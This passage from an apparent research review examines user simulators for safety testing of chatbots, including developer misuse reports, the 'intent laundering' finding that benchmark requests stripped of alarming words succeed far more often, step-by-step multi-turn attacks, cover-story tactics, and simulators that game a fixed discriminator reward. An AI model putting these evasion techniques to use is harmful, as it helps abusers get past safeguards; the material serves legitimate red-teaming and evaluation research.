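Persistence is harder to see in a single conversation. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian influence operation that returned after OpenAI had exposed it a year earlier, and that also used other companies' AI tools. In a case from the February 2026 report, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but status reports that the user later asked it to edit suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without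 its help.

A person who gives up on a chatbot may therefore still pursue the same goal elsewhere. A simulated user who quits after one refusal may be realistic within the conversation, while the person he represents opens another account or switches to another company's model. Most tests would record his quitting as a success for the target's safeguards.

Anthropic's reports describe a similar range of work. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) includes large-scale extortion, North Korean employment fraud, and ransomware sold by someone with only basic coding skills. The 2026 report of the same title covers December 2025 to August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, its seven areas of harm are cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, conventional weapons, biological misuse, fraud, and illicit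 distillation (training another model on Claude's answers without permission). Sexual content, which accounts for most of the toxicity in WildChat, is not among them. Anthropic decides which harms to investigate, so a harm's absence from the list doesn't establish that it is rare, but the report and WildChat clearly describe different populations.

Ordinary-looking requests create a problem for the standard test with an attacker, a target and a judge. If a fraudster asks for a translation and nothing in the message suggests fraud, a target that provides one has arguably done nothing wrong, so a faithful imitation of that fraudster would have a very low attack success rate. OpenAI says it looks at patterns of behaviour, not just single exchanges, because many prompts fall into a "gray zone" where the same request could be innocent or abusive. A test would similarly need an attacker that pursues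 one project over several conversations and a judge that sees them all.

The published case studies mostly summarise what users asked for, and what they reproduce tends to be the output, such as a fake membership card or a social media post. A tester can turn the summaries into instructions for a prompted attacker, but training a user simulator requires the users' actual messages, which the case studies mostly leave out.

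### Alarming words in benchmark prompts

Many safety tests use requests that state their purpose far more openly. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that AdvBench and HarmBench, the two sets of harmful requests that Kaur compared with real user queries, rely heavily on words such as "steal" and phrases such as "without getting caught", wording that a model with safety training can easily learn to refuse.

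The requests also repeat one another. At a similarity threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench's 520 requests were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equal number of school math problems. Even with a more lenient threshold of 0.9, Golchin and Wetter kept only 207 of the AdvBench requests for their experiment. A target that refuses to help with identity theft may therefore get credit several times for refusing nearly the same request.

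They then had a language model rewrite the requests to remove the alarming language but keep the harmful aim. Across ten models, the average success rate on AdvBench was 3.86% with the original requests and 87.54% with the rewritten ones. On HarmBench, the rate went up from 10.55% to 79.10%. StrongREJECT, which they had not used in designing the method, showed a similar jump, with 3.54% before the rewriting and 88.06% after it. The models included Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had refused nearly all of the original AdvBench requests.

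The increase of around 70 to 85 percentage points is too large to dismiss, but its exact size should be treated with some caution. GPT-5.1 both rewrote the requests and judged the replies, including whether a reply to a rewritten request still served the original aim, so a generous judge would inflate the rewritten score. The rewriting also changed more than the vocabulary, so alarming words alone may not explain the whole difference. On the other hand, the scoring was stricter for rewritten requests, since a reply to one counted only if it was both unsafe and practical, while a reply to an original request only had to be unsafe.

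The experiment is good evidence that these benchmarks leave a serious weakness untested, but much weaker evidence that real attackers write like the rewritten requests. Golchin and Wetter assert that even minimally skilled bad actors rarely use such overt language, but they support their account of real attacks with earlier literature on security and deception. They did not examine records of misuse, and a language model wrote their replacement requests.

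The developers' reports partly support them. Models refused direct requests for malware, and the requests that succeeded looked innocent. But the reports also show people trying the direct request first, and some discussing their fraud openly. The jailbreak prompts in WildChat are hardly subtle either. For example, Narotica includes a statement that it will ignore moral and legal limits.

Golchin and Wetter define a real attack as one that hides its intent, that the attacker has designed carefully, and that differs from everyday prompts. These criteria can conflict. A scammer's translation request hides its intent because it resembles an everyday prompt, and it takes no careful design. The definition fits a person trying to defeat a safety filter better than one who wants some work done and never encounters the filter.

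### Who gets caught, and who agreed to be recorded

Records of misuse overrepresent whatever a developer is good at detecting. Suppose that, of 1,000 malicious users, 900 make ordinary-looking requests and 100 make blatant ones. If the developer catches and bans 1% of the first group and half of the second, it will ban 9 users from the first and 50 from the second. Users who make blatant requests will then be 85% of the banned accounts but only 10% of the malicious users. An attacker model trained on the banned accounts would make blatant requests too often, even if every message in its training data was genuine.

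The largest collection in these reports covers only accounts that Anthropic caught. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after finding them through automated safeguards and its own investigations. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that 67.3% of them used AI for malware and other offensive tools. Writing malware may be the most common form of cyber misuse, or just one of the easier forms to recognise.

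Anthropic then used the analysis to improve its detection of high-risk behaviour, so later records may contain even more people who resemble those already caught. Publication narrows the sample further, since an organised network makes a better case study than somebody who asks one harmful question and leaves.

The people in the records can also mislead investigators. OpenAI relied mainly on scammers' own inputs to estimate their income and could not verify the figures. KJZZ reports that the Russian operatives in the October 2026 case took credit for events they had not caused. A simulator built from their status reports would also learn the exaggerations they wrote for their managers.

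Consent is simplest in WildChat, where users had to accept one notice about data collection and another about publication before they could start. Zhao and colleagues used automated tools to remove names, telephone numbers and other personal details, and replaced IP addresses with codes, but they acknowledge that users may still have revealed personal information. The agreement covers only the person typing, not other people mentioned in the conversation, such as a colleague or former partner.

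Records of fraud would be far more intrusive. The scammers in the February 2026 report pasted exchanges with their victims into the chatbot, and one of their status reports listed each victim's identity and the amount the group hoped to extract. OpenAI blacked out details before publishing an excerpt. Releasing complete logs would expose people who never used the chatbot and could teach other criminals working methods. A developer could train a simulator on such logs privately, but outside researchers would then have little way to check whom it imitates.

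Removing identities from chat records makes it harder to tell which conversations belong to the same person, and a simulator needs that information to learn how people split a project across conversations or return after a refusal. Zhao and colleagues point out that WildChat's hashed IP addresses and browser details make it possible to link some conversations. These details also make users easier to trace from one conversation to the next.

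## Training a model on the user's side of real conversations

Naous and colleagues also used those hashed addresses when they built UserLM-8b. They grouped each person's conversations together and tested the simulator only on people who were absent from its training data, because a simulator should be able to imitate people it has never seen. Most of the work was this kind of preparation. The training itself is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, except that the model learns to write the user's messages instead of the assistant's.

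### From a chat log to training samples

The researchers began with WildChat's 478,498 English conversations, many of which were near-copies of one another. One template appeared in as many as 81,196 conversations, about 17% of the total, and a model trained on all of them would have reproduced it far too often. To find such templates, the researchers counted recurring seven-word sequences in the opening messages and read the most common ones. They then removed the conversations built on templates, which left 384,336. Within each country, they assigned 90% of users to training and split the rest equally between validation (checking progress during training) and final testing.

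GPT-4o then read all of each conversation, including the chatbot's replies, and wrote an intent, a summary of the user's goal without specific details. The researchers gave it three examples they had written by hand. In one, the user asks whether a medicine called Allertine causes weight gain, then whether antihistamines do, and finally how much weight they would lose by giving up sugar for 40 days. The summary describes a user who wants to learn about ways to lose weight and how certain drugs affect weight.

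A conversation with K user messages becomes K + 1 training samples. This one has three messages, so it becomes four.

| Sample | What the model reads | What it learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The intent | The question about Allertine |
| 2 | The intent, the first question and its answer | The question about antihistamines |
| 3 | The intent, the first two questions and their answers | The question about giving up sugar |
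| 4 | The intent and the whole conversation | An end marker |

The end marker is a special token that the researchers added to the model's vocabulary. People usually stop typing without saying that they are leaving a chatbot, so the marker gives the model something to predict at that point.

Training reduces the following loss, summed over t from 1 to K + 1:

L = −Σ log p(uₜ | c, u₁, a₁, …, uₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁).

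Here c is the intent, uₜ is the user's message number t, aₜ is the assistant's reply to it, and the last u is the end marker. The log probability of a message is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. A token that the person really typed adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of 0.01. The loss is therefore high when the model gives a very low probability to what people really write, including their misspellings. The assistant's replies serve only as context and add nothing to the loss.

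The 343,951 training conversations produced 1,047,930 samples, and training took 227 hours on four graphics cards. One weakness is that every sample continues a real person's earlier messages, while a simulator used by a tester has to continue its own. One strange message can then lead to stranger ones, and the training loss never penalises a whole conversation for going wrong.

### How much to put in the intent

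Without an intent, the simulator would write about whatever WildChat users tend to want, which is often help with a piece of writing. A tester interested in forged parking permits might rarely see the topic come up. But if the intent contains everything the user will say, the simulator can only copy it. Naous and colleagues tried both extremes in early experiments and found an abstract goal more useful than either. An abstract intent for the permit would be something like "get help making a fake parking permit", which leaves open how bluntly to ask and when, if ever, to mention the city.

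They measured the benefit with perplexity, which here shows how poorly the simulator predicted messages that people had really written. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 7 is about as much uncertainty as choosing among seven equally likely tokens. On PRISM, a separate collection of 8,011 conversations between people and chatbots, UserLM-8b had a perplexity of 14.92 without the intent and 7.42 with it. Llama 3 8B Instruct, an assistant of the same size, scored 36.29 with the intent. These figures somewhat overstate the gain from the intent, because GPT-4o wrote each intent after reading the messages that the model then had to predict.

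An abstract intent also leaves the simulator room to invent details. In the model card for UserLM-8b, Microsoft warns that the simulator may add requirements that conflict with the intent, and recommends making the intent as specific as possible. This conflicts with the paper's advice, so a tester would have to find a compromise for each task. With malicious intents, the judge also has to check that the request is still malicious, because a helpful answer is no longer a failure if the simulator has drifted from asking for a fake permit to asking how to apply for a real one.

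### Why start from a base model

UserLM-8b was trained from the base version of Llama 3 8B, which had not been trained as an assistant. When Naous and colleagues repeated the training from the assistant version, the resulting simulator was a less convincing user. Its opening messages scored an average of 56.54 out of 100 for seeming human on an AI-text detector, compared with 80.21 for UserLM-8b. It also reused more of the intent's wording (8.88% of words, against 2.69% for UserLM-8b and 1.68% for real users) and was worse at predicting when people would end the conversation.

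Starting from a base model mainly helps with style and with how conversations end, while the assistant version was slightly better at staying in the user's role and pursuing the intent.

Naous and colleagues suggest that assistants learn from a lot of synthetic text, which is unlike anything users type. *User Simulation via Language Models*, a Berkeley dissertation, offers a broader explanation. It describes a base model as a mixture of the many voices in its training text, and holds that further training as an assistant suppresses the ambiguity and variety that real users show. On this view, fine-tuning a base model selects from voices it already has, while fine-tuning an assistant first has to undo that suppression.

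A user simulator can be useful even if it isn't trained from a base model. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, fine-tuned an assistant model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on WildChat users' messages. They then trained one small assistant through practice with this simulator, and another through practice with the same Qwen model prompted to play a user. In a study with 283 people, participants preferred the first assistant to the original, which had no such training, 58% of the time. They preferred the second to the original 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. In automated tests, adding personas made the prompted simulator more useful for training, but it still fell short of the fine-tuned one. This is some of the best evidence that training on real messages captures something about users that prompting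 misses, although the study tested how to improve an assistant, not how to measure its failure rate.

A base model also suits testers who want to simulate malicious users, because it has not been trained to refuse. For red teaming, the lack of safety training is closer to an advantage, though Naous and colleagues mention it as a risk because UserLM-8b may produce more toxic language than an assistant would.

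### UserLM-8b against a prompted user

Naous and colleagues compared UserLM-8b with assistants prompted to act as users. In a reasonable attempt at realism, they told the assistants that users make typos, avoid effort and spread information over several messages, and warned them not to overdo any of this.

| Measure | People | UserLM-8b | GPT-4o, prompted | GPT-4o-mini, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
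| Naturalness, 0 to 100 | 90.15 | 80.21 | 3.31 | 0.04 |
| Keeps the user's role | not measured | 93.95% | 38.85% | 80.20% |
| Sticks to its question | not measured | 94.65% | 70.95% | 88.70% |
| Predicts the end of a conversation (F1) | not applicable | 63.54 | 1.38 | 15.31 |

The naturalness score is the average confidence of Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, that a person wrote the message. It covers 2,000 opening messages of 50 to 200 tokens from each simulator, so it doesn't measure very short messages or how a simulated user behaves later in the conversation. Still, the difference between 80 and 3 is very large, and the typo instructions evidently did little to make GPT-4o's messages look human-written.

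To test whether a simulator keeps its role, the researchers had the simulated user ask a multiple-choice question. The assistant replied that it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o usually gave one, reverting to the assistant's role. GPT-4o-mini did so much less often, so GPT-4o's 38.85% is a poor guide to prompted assistants in general.

In a similar test, the assistant claimed not to know something and suggested another topic. UserLM-8b nearly always returned to its original question. It is hard to say whether that is realistic, because nobody measured how often people do the same.

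F1 combines precision P, the share of predicted endings that were real, with recall R, the share of real endings that the model predicted, as 2PR / (P + R). GPT-4o scored 1.38 because it almost never ended a conversation. UserLM-8b did far better, at 63.54, but still made many errors.

Some of these strengths come from training on real users in general, not from this recipe. *Know You First and Be You Better* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier simulator, also trained on real chat logs, that scored 77.73 for naturalness and kept its role 98.05% of the time in the same tests. UserLM-8b's clearest advantage over it is in ending conversations, where the earlier simulator had an F1 of 21.31.

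### Does a realistic user make the assistant fail?

In the UserLM-8b paper, Naous and colleagues simulated ten conversations for each of 65 math and programming tasks, with GPT-4o as the assistant. The assistant's success rate was 74.6% when a prompted GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. The researchers conclude that UserLM-8b, as the more realistic user, gives a better estimate of how GPT-4o performs with real people.

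The experiment cannot support that conclusion because it did not include real people attempting the same tasks. The lower score could be closer to the truth, but a breakdown in the paper's appendix gives some reason to suspect that it is too low.

| Task | User | Intent coverage | GPT-4o's score as assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | GPT-4o, prompted | 97.1% | 85% |
| Math | UserLM-8b | 76.5% | 46% |
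| Programming | GPT-4o, prompted | 79.1% | 70% |
| Programming | UserLM-8b | 76.6% | 63% |

Intent coverage is the share of the intent's details that the simulator conveys at some point in the conversation. On programming tasks, the two simulators conveyed nearly the same share, and GPT-4o's score fell by only 7 points. On math tasks, UserLM-8b left out almost a quarter of the details, and GPT-4o's score fell by 39 points. The averages imply that math made up about a third of the tasks and accounted for about 70% of the overall drop.

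Every detail in the math problems was necessary for the solution, so no assistant could solve a problem if the user left one out. If the incomplete math conversations contained half the details on average, only 53% of the conversations would have been complete, and a perfect assistant could not have done much better than GPT-4o's 46%. The real distribution may be different, but missing information could explain most of the drop.

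Invented demands may have contributed to the assistant's failures. In 43.8% of conversations, UserLM-8b made demands that were not in the intent, compared with 1.1% for the prompted GPT-4o. Some were harmless, such as an example of the desired output. Others added constraints, such as a ban on certain built-in functions. An assistant that obeys an invented constraint may fail a test written for the original task.

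The researchers also restricted UserLM-8b in this experiment because its unfiltered messages were not good enough. They discarded messages of more than 25 words because longer ones tended to reveal the whole problem at once. They also banned the end marker and stopped messages from beginning with "I", "You" or "Here". These limits, which the prompted users did not have, partly explain why the simulator revealed its problem bit by bit.

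In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) introduce a successor, UserLM-2.0, and likewise warn that a simulator's omissions can look like the assistant's failures.

Real people leave things out too, so a good simulator should, but it may leave out more than they do. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing comparison with people, though on different tasks. In the study, 451 people played customers in 165 airline and retail scenarios, and 31 simulators played the same scenarios against the same AI agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most general-purpose assistants playing the customer, up to 77.8%, which supports the view that prompted users are too easy. It did worse with UserLM-8b than with people.

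Zhou and colleagues blame UserLM-8b's limited ability to follow a complicated role, and their examples are consistent with that explanation. It sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. It also included 4.8 names, order numbers and similar identifiers per message, compared with 2.6 for people, the opposite of the sparse style it is supposed to have learned. It scored 62.0 on an overall index of resemblance to the human customers, while the best prompted assistant scored 76.0 and people scored 92.7 against one another. The comparison is somewhat unfair to UserLM-8b, because it was trained with short abstract goals rather than detailed instructions, and the human customers were themselves playing a part. But it shows that a simulator can be more difficult for an assistant to handle than real people are without being more like them.

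In a safety test, a simulated user who omits part of the intent could make the target look safer or less safe than it is. A simulated forger who never names the document may receive only a vague reply, which the judge passes as safe. One who doesn't say that the permit is fake may get a usable template, and a judge that was given the intent may count this as a failure even though the target had no reason to refuse. Testers using a trained simulator should therefore report intent coverage alongside the attack success rate, and ideally calculate the success rate separately for conversations that conveyed the whole intent.

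### Labels that look ahead

Simulators of this kind learn from descriptions written after the conversation ended. A description may therefore depend on what the assistant did, which nobody knew when the user typed the first message. Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable User Simulation*, call the resulting problem look-ahead bias and show that it can occur even if the simulator imitates its training data perfectly.

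Their example is a shopping assistant that recommends one of two items. Customers buy the good item 80% of the time and the bad one 20%. The old assistant recommended each equally often, so half of the logged conversations have the label "purchase". A new assistant always recommends the good item and should make a sale 80% of the time. But the simulator draws its label before the assistant recommends anything, and half of those labels are still "purchase". The simulated customers therefore buy only 50% of the time, and the simulation doesn't show the improvement.

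In general, the simulator misjudges the probability of a conversation by a factor that multiplies with every reply from the assistant. For a single label z, the factor for one reply is

P(z | conversation before the reply) / P(z | conversation including the reply),

with both probabilities taken from the old logs. In the shopping example it is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, and 0.625 × 80% is the 50% that the simulator produces. The factor is always 1 only if the assistant's replies have no bearing on the label.

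An attacker simulator trained on conversations labelled by outcome can learn the weaknesses of the old target model as well as the behaviour of the attackers. In a hypothetical set of logs, half of the people who want a fake permit open by saying it is a film prop, and half ask outright. The old target helped with 80% of the cover stories and 20% of the direct requests, so 80% of the conversations labelled "got the permit" open with the film prop. A simulator given that label will also open with the film prop 80% of the time, whereas real people did so half the time. Against a new target with a different weakness, it will keep favouring the cover story that worked on the old one.

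Labels that seem to describe a person can have the same defect. Wang and colleagues' simulator conditions on a user profile inferred from the conversation, and Tennenholtz and colleagues count it among the methods at risk. A label such as "easily frustrated" may describe a short-tempered user or a patient one who got five useless answers. UserLM-8b's intents are better than outcome labels because they describe a goal, but GPT-4o wrote them from complete conversations. In the Allertine example, the intent mentions losing weight from the first sample on, although the person didn't bring it up until the third question. The person may have had that goal from the start, or one of the chatbot's answers may have suggested it.

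Tennenholtz and colleagues tested the effect on WildChat conversations with more than one exchange. The real conversations averaged 4.31 turns. Those from a simulator trained with a summary of how each conversation went averaged 7.37, apparently because the simulator kept going until everything in the summary had happened. It made highly detailed requests 24.5% of the time, compared with 11.5% for people.

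The paper's preferred remedy is to label the user's state separately at each turn, using only what has happened so far. This reduced the average conversation to 4.78 turns, but highly detailed requests stayed at 21.1%, so the claim that it resolves the distortions is too strong. Real users refined their requests step by step in 48.4% of cases. Every simulator fell well short of that, including one trained without labels (32.3%), so look-ahead bias in the labels can't be the main reason for the gap.

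Two other remedies are to use only facts that were settled before the conversation began, and to give the simulator a description of the assistant it is about to face. The second, combined with turn-by-turn states, did well in a test with shopping conversations. People wrote 11.7 words per message to a terse new assistant. A simulator with ordinary labels wrote 25.4, and one with both the assistant description and turn-by-turn states wrote 11.8. A safety tester can provide such a description only if the target's developer is willing to share the target's instructions.

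### What changes when the intent is malicious

UserLM-8b can be given a malicious intent like any other, but most of the flagged messages in its training data, WildChat, are sexual, so it has few examples of how users pursue other malicious goals. Given an intent to commit fraud, it probably writes as an ordinary user would if they wanted to commit fraud. That may be accurate for the romance scammer who wanted tax advice, but it is less likely to be accurate for the malware developer who split his project into innocent-looking pieces.

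Cleaning the data can make the shortage worse. Gul and colleagues trained UserLM-2.0 on only the non-toxic part of a later WildChat release, which is sensible for a general simulator but not for a malicious one. Removing near-copies stops a handful of heavy users from dominating the training, but many real attackers paste in popular jailbreaks, and a model trained without the repeats cannot learn how common this is.

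The intents are also a problem, because GPT-4o writes them from the conversation alone, and careful criminals reveal little of their purpose there. If a fraudster asked for a translation of a polite message, GPT-4o would give the intent as "translate a message", and the simulator would learn nothing about fraud from it. Somebody who knows the case would have to write the intent, which a developer's investigators could do but a researcher with only a public log could not.

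Refusals matter much more in malicious conversations than in ordinary ones, and the training samples represent them badly. Suppose a user asks for the permit, is refused, leaves, and tries again in a new conversation with a better story. The first conversation produces a sample in which the correct response to a refusal is the end marker. The second produces an opening message with no refusal before it. The simulator learns from these samples that some users give up and others begin with a good story, but not that the same user did both. A researcher could fix this by joining consecutive conversations from the same hashed address before making the samples.

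Attackers also change their methods. The WildChat users who tried to get round refusals in 2023 and 2024 were attacking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and they kept using the methods that worked. A simulator trained on their messages will repeat those methods against a current target, although the people it imitates have presumably switched to new ones. Ordinary requests also become dated, but nobody is trying to block them.

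### Learning the role from simulated villains

Real examples are scarce, so synthetic ones can be used instead. In *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026) needed a malicious user for thousands of practice conversations to train a monitor, a small model that watches a conversation and advises the target model when to question the user, change direction or refuse. Assistants with safety training might drop the role or refuse the goal, so the researchers fine-tuned a user model on simulated dialogues in which the user pursues a stated malicious goal over several messages. At each turn, this model writes private reasoning and then a message based on the goal and the conversation so far.

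Like UserLM-8b, Guo and colleagues' model learns from examples to produce the user's next message. Real people wrote UserLM-8b's examples, so lowering its loss brings it closer to how some group of people types. Guo and colleagues' model learned from simulated users, so lowering its loss brings it closer to the simulator. If the simulated malicious users were too orderly and articulate, the trained model will be too, and more consistently. The training achieved its purpose of solving the refusal problem, but it didn't make the simulated users more realistic.

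For the final tests, the researchers used a different attacker, a prompted Qwen3-14B that followed a written plan of about four steps. Against Llama 3.1 8B, a single message stating the whole harmful goal drew a harmful response in 9.85% of cases, while the step-by-step conversation did so in 86.36%. For GPT-5-mini, the rates were 0% and 14.39%. With the monitor, the multi-turn rates dropped to 9.85% for Llama and 0.76% for GPT-5-mini. Because the monitor had not trained with this attacker, the drop suggests that it learned more than the quirks of one attacker. But both attackers were language models, and the second had a plan that most real users would lack. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users can't capture the diversity of real adversaries, and they propose a study pairing people of varying skill with AI assistants.

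They also decided not to release their malicious user model. Microsoft did release UserLM-8b for research, and anyone can download it. Naous and colleagues note that current detectors have trouble recognising its messages as AI-written, and call for new detectors that can tell simulated users from real ones. A model that passes as an ordinary chatbot user could, for example, flood a public chatbot with fake conversations. The chatbot's operator would struggle to filter these out, and they could end up in the next collection of supposedly human messages. A version trained on real fraudsters' messages would be riskier still, since it might be able to continue a scam as well as test for one.

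## Rewarding a simulator for sounding human

Supervised fine-tuning scores single messages, so it doesn't penalise a simulator for leaving out half of the intent over a whole conversation. Gul and colleagues measured how much of the intent simulators conveyed by dividing it into sub-goals, the separate things a user should ask for or mention. UserLM-8b, which was trained by imitation alone, conveyed 88% of the intent when it had one sub-goal but only 47% when it had seven. About 31% of UserLM-8b's messages conveyed no sub-goal, compared with 7% of real users' messages.

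Prompted assistants have the opposite weakness. With seven sub-goals, GPT-5.6 Luna conveyed 78% of the intent, but only about 1% of its conversations passed for human. With UserLM-2.0, released in October 2026, Gul and colleagues tried to build a simulator that both conveys the intent and sounds human. They trained it first by imitation, then by reinforcement learning that rewards whole conversations.

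### The reward for a conversation

For the imitation stage, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on users' messages from a later and larger WildChat release. They kept only 199,249 of its 3.2 million conversations, mainly because they dropped those with a single user message. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is an assistant model, whereas the experiments with UserLM-8b had favoured a base model. The new simulator still scored as more human than UserLM-8b on all three detectors in the study, although the different training data may explain this.

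In the second stage, the simulator practised on 10,000 new intents. It held eight conversations about each one with Qwen3.5-9B, a small assistant, and could write up to six messages per conversation. The training compared each conversation's reward with the average for its group of eight, then made the messages in above-average conversations more likely and those in below-average ones less likely. The reward was

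quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination).

| Part | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Whether the simulator avoids copying the intent, repeating its own messages and writing the assistant's replies | 0 or 1 |
| Coverage | The share of sub-goals that the user's messages convey | 0 to 1 |
| Naturalness | Whether a discriminator, a classifier that tells real users from simulated ones, puts the chance that the user is real above 50% | 0 or 1 |
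| Termination | Whether the user ends the conversation after conveying every sub-goal (0.2), ends it too early (−0.2) or never ends it (0) | −0.2, 0 or 0.2 |

The simulator saw only an abstract intent, while the model that judged coverage had the list of sub-goals. The simulator therefore couldn't earn the coverage reward by paraphrasing the list.

Suppose the intent is to get help applying for a parking permit, and the sub-goals are to ask about the documents, the fee, the waiting time and whether a rented car qualifies. Four conversations with invented scores show how the formula works.

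| Conversation | Quality | Coverage | Naturalness | Termination | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks everything in one polished message, then ends | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Asks three of the questions the way a person might, then ends | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | −0.2 | 1.55 |
| Asks all four the way a person might, then ends | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Asks all four but repeats a message word for word | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |

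The average is about 1.24, so training would favour the second and third conversations, slightly discourage the first and strongly discourage the fourth. The second conversation scores higher than the first, even though it leaves out a question and ends too early, because convincing the discriminator earns as much reward as conveying every sub-goal.

The termination reward could make the simulator too persistent in a safety test. Gul and colleagues derived each intent from what a real user went on to say, so the real users expressed nearly all of their intent almost by definition. A tester, however, writes the malicious intent in advance. A real person with that intent might give up after one refusal, but this reward would train the simulator to continue.

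### Why the discriminator has to change

The naturalness reward comes from adversarial training, in which a discriminator learns to tell real users from simulated ones and the simulator learns to fool it. Gul and colleagues used a classifier with 395 million parameters as the discriminator. They gave it the intent and the user's messages but not the assistant's replies, because the real and simulated conversations involved different assistants, whose differing styles revealed which users were real.

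If a discriminator sees equal numbers of real and simulated conversations, the best possible estimate that conversation x is real is

p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_sim(x)),

where the two terms are the probabilities that a person and the simulator would produce it. Suppose 5% of people open with a long message of a certain kind, and the simulator does so 2% of the time. The estimate for such a conversation is 5/7, or 71%, which earns the reward. Training then makes the long opening more common. Once the simulator uses it 20% of the time, the correct estimate is 5/25, or 20%, and the reward should disappear. A discriminator that stopped learning earlier will still give 71%, however, and the simulator can go on to use the same opening every time.

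Something like this happened in early experiments with a fixed discriminator. Within 75 training steps, the simulator had maximised its naturalness reward by writing much longer messages in fewer turns. For UserLM-2.0, the researchers therefore retrained the discriminator every 25 steps. Half of the new training data came from the latest 25 steps and half from earlier ones, so that the simulator couldn't raise its reward by returning to an earlier exploit.

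Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025), in *DIAL*, had built a similar loop from conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot. Their discriminator estimates the probability p that the user is real after each message, and the score for message t is the change in the log-odds:

rₜ = log(pₜ / (1 − pₜ)) − log(pₜ₋₁ / (1 − pₜ₋₁)).

If one message lowers the estimate from 0.6 to 0.3, its score is −1.25. Scoring each message shows which one revealed the simulator, whereas UserLM-2.0 receives a single reward for the whole conversation. Zhu and colleagues sampled eight alternatives to the lowest-scoring messages, trained the simulator to prefer good alternatives to bad ones, and then trained a new discriminator.

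Three rounds of training restored some of the varied vocabulary that supervised fine-tuning had removed, and made simulated sessions considerably harder to detect. The fine-tuned simulators also showed negative and resistant behaviour that prompted models did not. These users resemble a hostile user more than someone planning a dinner does, but they came to the chatbot for help and had no reason to hide what they wanted.

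### What UserLM-2.0 gained

Gul and colleagues tested each simulator on 2,000 intents, with four conversations per intent. They called a conversation valid if it passed the quality check, ended properly, conveyed at least 80% of the intent and passed for human. To pass for human, it had to score at least 0.5 on any one of three detectors: one trained on that simulator's output, one trained on the output of many simulators, and Pangram, the commercial detector also used to test UserLM-8b.

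| Source of the user's messages | Intent coverage | Passed for human | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 96.0% | 100% | 80.2% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0% | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| UserLM-2.0 before reinforcement learning | 76.0% | 68.2% | 27.8% |
| Suh and colleagues' simulator | 60.7% | 40.9% | 14.1% |
| UserLM-8b | 64.2% | 50.2% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 79.7% | 10.2% | 6.7% |

UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations more than three times as often as Suh and colleagues' simulator, the best of those already released. The figure for real users is below 100% partly because the automatic judges rejected some genuine conversations, so they probably rejected some good simulated ones too. Long intents remain difficult. When an intent had seven sub-goals, only 12.6% of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid, though no earlier simulator reached 1%.

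Reinforcement learning mostly improved how well the simulator carried out the intent. Coverage rose by 12 percentage points, and the simulator ended 82.8% of conversations properly, up from 62.5%. The share of conversations that passed for human rose by less than 4 points.

The pace of the conversations also became more realistic. Real users disclosed 56% of their intent in their first message, while two prompted assistants, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro, disclosed 70–77%. UserLM-2.0 disclosed less in its first message than those assistants but still conveyed 90% of the intent by the end of the conversation, compared with 68% for UserLM-8b. These figures cover intents that took the real user at most six messages. UserLM-2.0 also returned to earlier sub-goals about as often as people do, but it used a median of 59 words per sub-goal, compared with 34 for real users.

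Guo and colleagues' attacker drew many more harmful responses with a step-by-step conversation than with one message stating its whole goal. An attacker that reveals too much at the start may therefore make the target look safer than it is.

The naturalness results are less favourable when each detector is considered separately. Each score below is the detector's average estimate of the probability that a person wrote the text. For Pangram, it is the average share of the text attributed to a person.

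| Detector | Before reinforcement learning | UserLM-2.0 | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on that simulator | 25.3 | 9.4 | 96.4 |
| Trained on many simulators | 50.7 | 36.1 | 84.3 |
| Pangram | 50.7 | 59.2 | 85.1 |

Two of the three detectors recognised UserLM-2.0 more easily than the version trained only by imitation. The overall pass rate still rose because a conversation needs to fool only one detector, and the simulator's score on Pangram went up. Gul and colleagues' claim that they improved the simulator's handling of the task without sacrificing naturalness therefore depends on Pangram, which looks for text by AI assistants in general. Reinforcement learning seems to have left patterns that a detector can easily learn from examples.

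### When a naturalness reward backfires

To see how much the retrained discriminator contributed, Gul and colleagues trained other versions from the same starting point.

| Source of the naturalness reward | Passed for human | Valid |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator retrained every 25 steps | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| No naturalness reward | 42.0% | 20.7% |
| Language model choosing the real conversation from a pair | 24.5% | 7.0% |
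| Language model giving a score from 1 to 5 | 14.0% | 10.5% |
| Fixed discriminator | 11.3% | 7.8% |

Rewarding only the task lowered the pass rate from 68.2% to 42.0%, so training a simulator to carry out its intent makes it less natural. Adding the retrained discriminator more than made up for this loss, but the other three naturalness rewards took the simulator further from real users than the task rewards alone did, because it learned to satisfy a faulty measure. It settled on a narrow range of message lengths and numbers of turns with the fixed discriminator, and eventually wrote up to 400 words per message with the language models as judges.

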